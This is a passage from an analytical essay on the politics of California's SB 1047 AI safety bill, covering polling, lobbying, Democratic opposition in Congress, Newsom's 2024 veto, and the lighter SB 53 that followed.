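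Binder told voters that companies building the most powerful systems would have to test them before release. If a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question did not mention costs or any argument against the bill. YouGov used nearly the same words four months later, so its result is better evidence that people like this description than that they liked the bill. Both questions also referred to "California companies", the same mistake about the bill's scope that Wiener had corrected in Y Combinator's letter.

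In the Chamber's question, the pollster described a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed". The pollster told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies would leave the state. Just before this, the pollster had told them that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. Even after hearing all this, fewer than half of the respondents opposed the bill.

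Some of this was accurate when the poll began. The bill still included the Frontier Model Division, which legislators removed three days after the interviews ended, and fines of that size were possible for the largest models. The claim about small startups was the serious distortion, because since June the bill had applied only to models costing more than $100 million. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

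Politico's coverage is most open to criticism over this poll. According to The American Prospect, Politico's California newsletter carried the result shortly before the final votes, when the Chamber had not yet published the full questions. By then, the bill no longer included the new agency. The article acknowledges that the newsletter mentioned other polls with very different results, so Politico's readers had some warning. Lovely obtained and published the wording, and says the newsletter's writers did not answer his questions before publication.

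When YouGov asked respondents whether they supported the bill, 78 percent said yes, 12 percent said no and 10 percent were unsure. A second question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject it, with no option to be unsure. On that question, 80 percent chose sign, the figure the sponsor used in its headline, and 20 percent chose reject. Removing the "unsure" option added two points to the bill's support and eight to its opposition.

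The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians several times and found 59 percent support in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent later that month. Its director wrote the most useful of these polls with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters were in favour, two and a half times as many as were opposed. Since a supporter and a critic had agreed on the questions, this is probably a better guide than either 77 or 28 percent, though it still measures what people thought of a bill that a pollster had just described to them.

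### Lobbyists and money in Sacramento and Washington

Olle accused the industry of running a "multi-million dollar campaign" against the bill. State lobbying reports can't confirm or refute this, because companies list the bills they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. An Amazon report for the last quarter of 2024, indexed by California Target Book, lists SB 1047 alongside alcohol policy.

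Google reported spending more than $10.7 million in the third quarter, which CalMatters (2024) called the largest quarterly lobbying total in a decade. Nearly $10 million of it went to two associations for public campaigns, including advertising. The total covers more than Google's opposition to SB 1047. LAist found that Google's report named more than 30 bills, and that summer the company was also fighting a proposal to make large platforms pay for local journalism.

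Federal figures are even less useful for this purpose because they cover lobbying of Congress and federal agencies. For the same quarter, Axios (2024) reported $430,000 for OpenAI, $220,000 for Anthropic and $450,000 for a16z, which was down from $660,000 in the previous quarter.

Politico reported in May 2024, as quoted in Obsolete, that a new wave of AI lobbyists was gaining "the upper hand" in Washington. Technology giants, startups and venture capitalists were spending millions to persuade Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were exaggerated, and were succeeding. After California's Senate passed SB 1047 that month, similar interests turned to Sacramento. They failed to stop the bill in the legislature, then concentrated on the governor.

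According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Politico reported in August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year. They included Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. That month, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

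## The split among Democrats and Newsom's veto

Some of the bill's most influential opponents in August 2024 were Democrats, although its author was a Democrat and the party held the governorship and both houses of the California legislature. Eight of the state's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill almost two weeks before the Assembly voted on it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against it the same week.

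### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected first. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly. On 15 August she and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* names the others as Anna Eshoo, Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. The Appropriations Committee amended the bill that day, so on 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the new version should not pass either.

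Lofgren thought the science was too young for such a law. She said the bill relied on guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that did not yet exist. Developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet their liability would depend on the answer. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied on 11 August that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of large models, and that the leading developers had made safety commitments in Seoul. He argued that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never pass anything. Lofgren was right that developers would have had to use their own judgement. The August amendments made this less of a problem, because a developer can take reasonable care before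 a standard test exists.

Her argument about open models was stronger. She said small companies could build on advanced models only because bigger companies gave them away, and she expected the bigger companies to stop if they became liable for what strangers did with the models. She cited a federal report from the previous month, which advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them. She also objected to "kill switches", arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener repeated that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, but he did not address her point about liability. Because the August text still made the original developer responsible for cheap modifications of its model, a cautious company might well have decided not to release an open model.

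The members also complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that Congress often puts many proposals on a subject into one package, whereas Sacramento considers them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills on such subjects and said that about 30 of the session's 50 or more AI bills were still alive. He also denied that his bill was about existential risk. He said it concerned new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all treated as serious possibilities.

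Lofgren warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models from the state, as Meta had just done with some of its models in Europe. Wiener replied, as he had to the startups in July, that moving would not exempt a company from the bill.

The letter of 19 August addressed who should regulate AI. House Science Committee Democrats published it with a reminder from Lofgren and Eshoo that the two had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against attempts in Washington to override them. On AI, they thought the state should defer to the federal government. They argued that a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. To prevent biological and chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

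Supporters thought this was a weak argument from members of a Congress that had passed so little. In Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Congress had hardly regulated technology "since computers used floppy disks", and he repeated the complaint to OpenAI six days later. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, Gandhi called it "frankly surprising" to see members "mired in gridlock" try to obstruct the state. Some of California's delegation did not always want the state to wait for Congress. Representative Doris Matsui's office later published a letter in which she and other California members opposed a House Republican plan for a moratorium on state AI laws.

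Lofgren and Eshoo did support the bill's CalCompute provision and whistleblower protections, and they called its new public reporting requirements a positive change. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and the letter's signers to take the lead on the provisions they had praised, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

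### Pelosi and the succession to her seat

Pelosi's statement was shorter and less technical than Lofgren's letters. She said that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and that it was "more harmful than helpful", according to The Voice of San Francisco. She wanted California to lead on AI, but with a better bill. She referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued that SB 1047 would hurt startups and academic researchers.

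*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024), an article in Fortune, credited Politico with the news that Wiener had his eye on Pelosi's House seat and might one day run against her daughter Christine. *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, described the idea that Pelosi opposed the bill because of this possible contest, and named Politico as the outlet that "first reported the story". "The story" could mean the motive or just the rivalry, and neither article quotes Politico's wording.

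Wiener's ambition to succeed Pelosi is well documented. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* also said in August 2024 that people expected him to run when she retired, and he did. The electoral motive attributed to Pelosi is an inference, and she rejected it on KQED's radio programme Forum on 29 August. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico. She said she wanted to keep California from going down a bad path, and that her concern had "nothing to do with elections".

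A denial from the person accused is weak evidence, but there are other reasons to doubt the accusation. Lofgren had objected a week before the House members' joint letter, and a contest for a San Francisco seat doesn't explain why members from San Jose or San Diego would sign it. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also wanted more work done on the bill. Pelosi made the same arguments as they did, so she could have reached her position without considering her daughter.

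In 2018, Pelosi had appeared beside Wiener to promote his state net neutrality bill, which would stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over others, and said it was "a joy to behold" him take up the cause (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). Her later opposition to SB 1047 might suggest that the succession to her seat mattered. It might equally reflect whom each bill would restrain, since SB 1047 applied to an industry centred in and around her district. Local economic interest could also explain the positions of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, who represented Silicon Valley, and is probably a better explanation of the split than family rivalry.

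Pelosi later decided to retire after nearly four decades in the House and endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, to succeed her. KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Wiener still kept a steady lead in the polls, and lists AI among the issues facing the city. Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, the day after the election, when she trailed 44.5 to 55.5 percent in a partial count (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). Pelosi will leave the seat in January 2027.

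Wiener's opponent in November was Chan, so the general election was not the contest with Christine Pelosi that Fortune had mentioned. Nancy Pelosi's endorsement shows that she preferred someone else for the seat in 2026. It is weak evidence about why she opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, because by 2026 she had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

### Newsom before the veto

Newsom rarely takes a position on a bill before it reaches him, and he gave few clues about this one. Wiener told KQED in August that he had made the latest changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, when the state had a huge budget deficit. He said Newsom "gives bills a fair shake". But in early September KQED reported that Newsom had recently seemed to embrace AI, which raised doubts about how much he wanted to regulate it.

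Newsom made his most extensive comments on the bill in mid-September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. He appeared on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. Newsom said he wanted to "maintain our dominance" in technology but also felt responsible for addressing the more extreme concerns about AI. He said the bill had "created its own weather system". Backstage, he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing it. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* also quotes him saying that, with a bill like this, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was".

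That remark was probably half a joke, but it raised the question of who was calling. As the previous section described, a16z had hired a lobbyist close to the governor. The Los Angeles Times also reported that Google's founders attended Newsom's wedding in 2008, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall that would have removed him from office. Yet he did not always do what the industry wanted. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed, and at Dreamforce he signed bills against election deepfakes.

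### The veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he first described the AI industry's importance to the state, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then criticized the bill on several grounds.

Newsom's main objection concerned size. He questioned whether the state should regulate models by their cost and computing power or by the risks they posed. He said that because the bill covered only the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made much the same argument in April. A size threshold does miss some dangerous models, but this is an argument for a wider bill, whereas Newsom's next concern was that the bill would curtail innovation.

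He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the use determines the risk. It suits the bill's own subject less well, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen has that ability whatever its owner sells it for. The newsletter thezvi, whose author supported the bill, argued that if developers may build unsafe systems, the state cannot enforce rules about what people then do with them.

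Newsom's third criticism was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and said any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill partly provided for this by allowing the Government Operations Agency to update the bill's thresholds.

Newsom agreed with Wiener, against other opponents of the bill, on two points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors must face severe consequences. He also said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren and Eshoo had told the Assembly's speaker the opposite. House Science Committee Democrats still published Lofgren's praise for the veto, in which she repeated that AI should be a federal matter.

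Wiener answered that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. That complaint is fair, because the message's main objection applied to every version since February. Nathan Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", and Teri Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry".

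Both sides claimed to be protecting the public from big companies. Pelosi, Google and OpenAI all thanked Newsom for the veto. Pelosi thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*.

The legislature could have overridden the veto, but the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* explains that this takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and would have been unusual. In the 80-member Assembly, an override required 54 votes, six more than the bill received in August.

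### Politico's account of the veto

Politico published a longer article by Jeremy White and Lara Korte within three days. Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024), a page posted on 2 October by a nonprofit that the article quoted, gives the article's title as "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". The page's own heading is "Politico: Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley Quash AI Safety Effort", which may be another Politico headline or the nonprofit's own summary. This heading blames the governor and the industry by name rather than politics in general.

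The page reproduces one sentence of the article's argument, that the bill's defeat "underscored the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far". It also quotes Jason Green-Lowe, the nonprofit's director, who said the bill "would have spurred Congress to act" and could have "bought us some time". Green-Lowe supported the bill, and Congress's record on privacy is a reason to doubt his prediction. California passed its own privacy law years earlier, and Wiener himself had pointed out to Lofgren that Congress still had not passed one.

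Newsom's veto message mentions no politics of this kind. He presented the veto as a judgement about how best to regulate AI, and his criticisms closely matched those of the bill's opponents. That would be expected whether they had persuaded him or he wanted a respectable reason to do what they asked. His silence while legislators were amending the bill is some evidence for the political explanation, because he could have asked for technical changes if his objections were technical. But he also signed a dozen or more AI bills that month, which is evidence against the idea that he would reject all regulation the industry disliked. Politico's phrase "seen as going too far" fits both explanations, since it doesn't specify who saw the bill that way or whether they were right.

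### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state develop "responsible guardrails". He asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The bill's supporters had some reason to be suspicious of Li's appointment, because Pelosi had cited her as an authority against the bill.

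The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill but recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with more public information about companies' safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

Two of the group's principles bear on Newsom's criticisms. The group called thresholds, including those based on computing power, "often imperfect but necessary tools", and advised the state to revise them as technology changed. It also said that evidence should include modelling, simulations and historical comparison as well as harms that had already occurred. This was closer to Wiener's position than to that of Lofgren, who had asked for a focus on demonstrable risks. However, the group accepted that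 experts disagreed about how likely severe harms were.

Wiener used the report to write SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law is much closer to SB 1047 in scope than in enforcement.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million |
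| Harms addressed | Mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety protocol | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Usually within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | No new liability for harms caused by AI |
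| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Included | Included |

Scott Wiener's office writes in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate SB 53. But a company that publishes its protocol, follows it and reports incidents has done most of what the law requires, even if a court might have found the protocol inadequate under SB 1047.

Newsom thus signed a law that used a company's size and its model's computing power to decide who had to comply, a year after he had said such a test gave false security. He can't have been opposed to all such thresholds. He may have minded a crude threshold less when it brought lighter duties, or the duties may have been his main concern all along. Either way, the provisions missing from the second bill, above all liability for harm, were the ones companies had fought hardest.

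SB 53 also makes it more credible that Democrats in Congress split over policy. Its main provisions are public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the same three that Lofgren and Eshoo praised in August 2024 while asking the Assembly to reject the rest of SB 1047.
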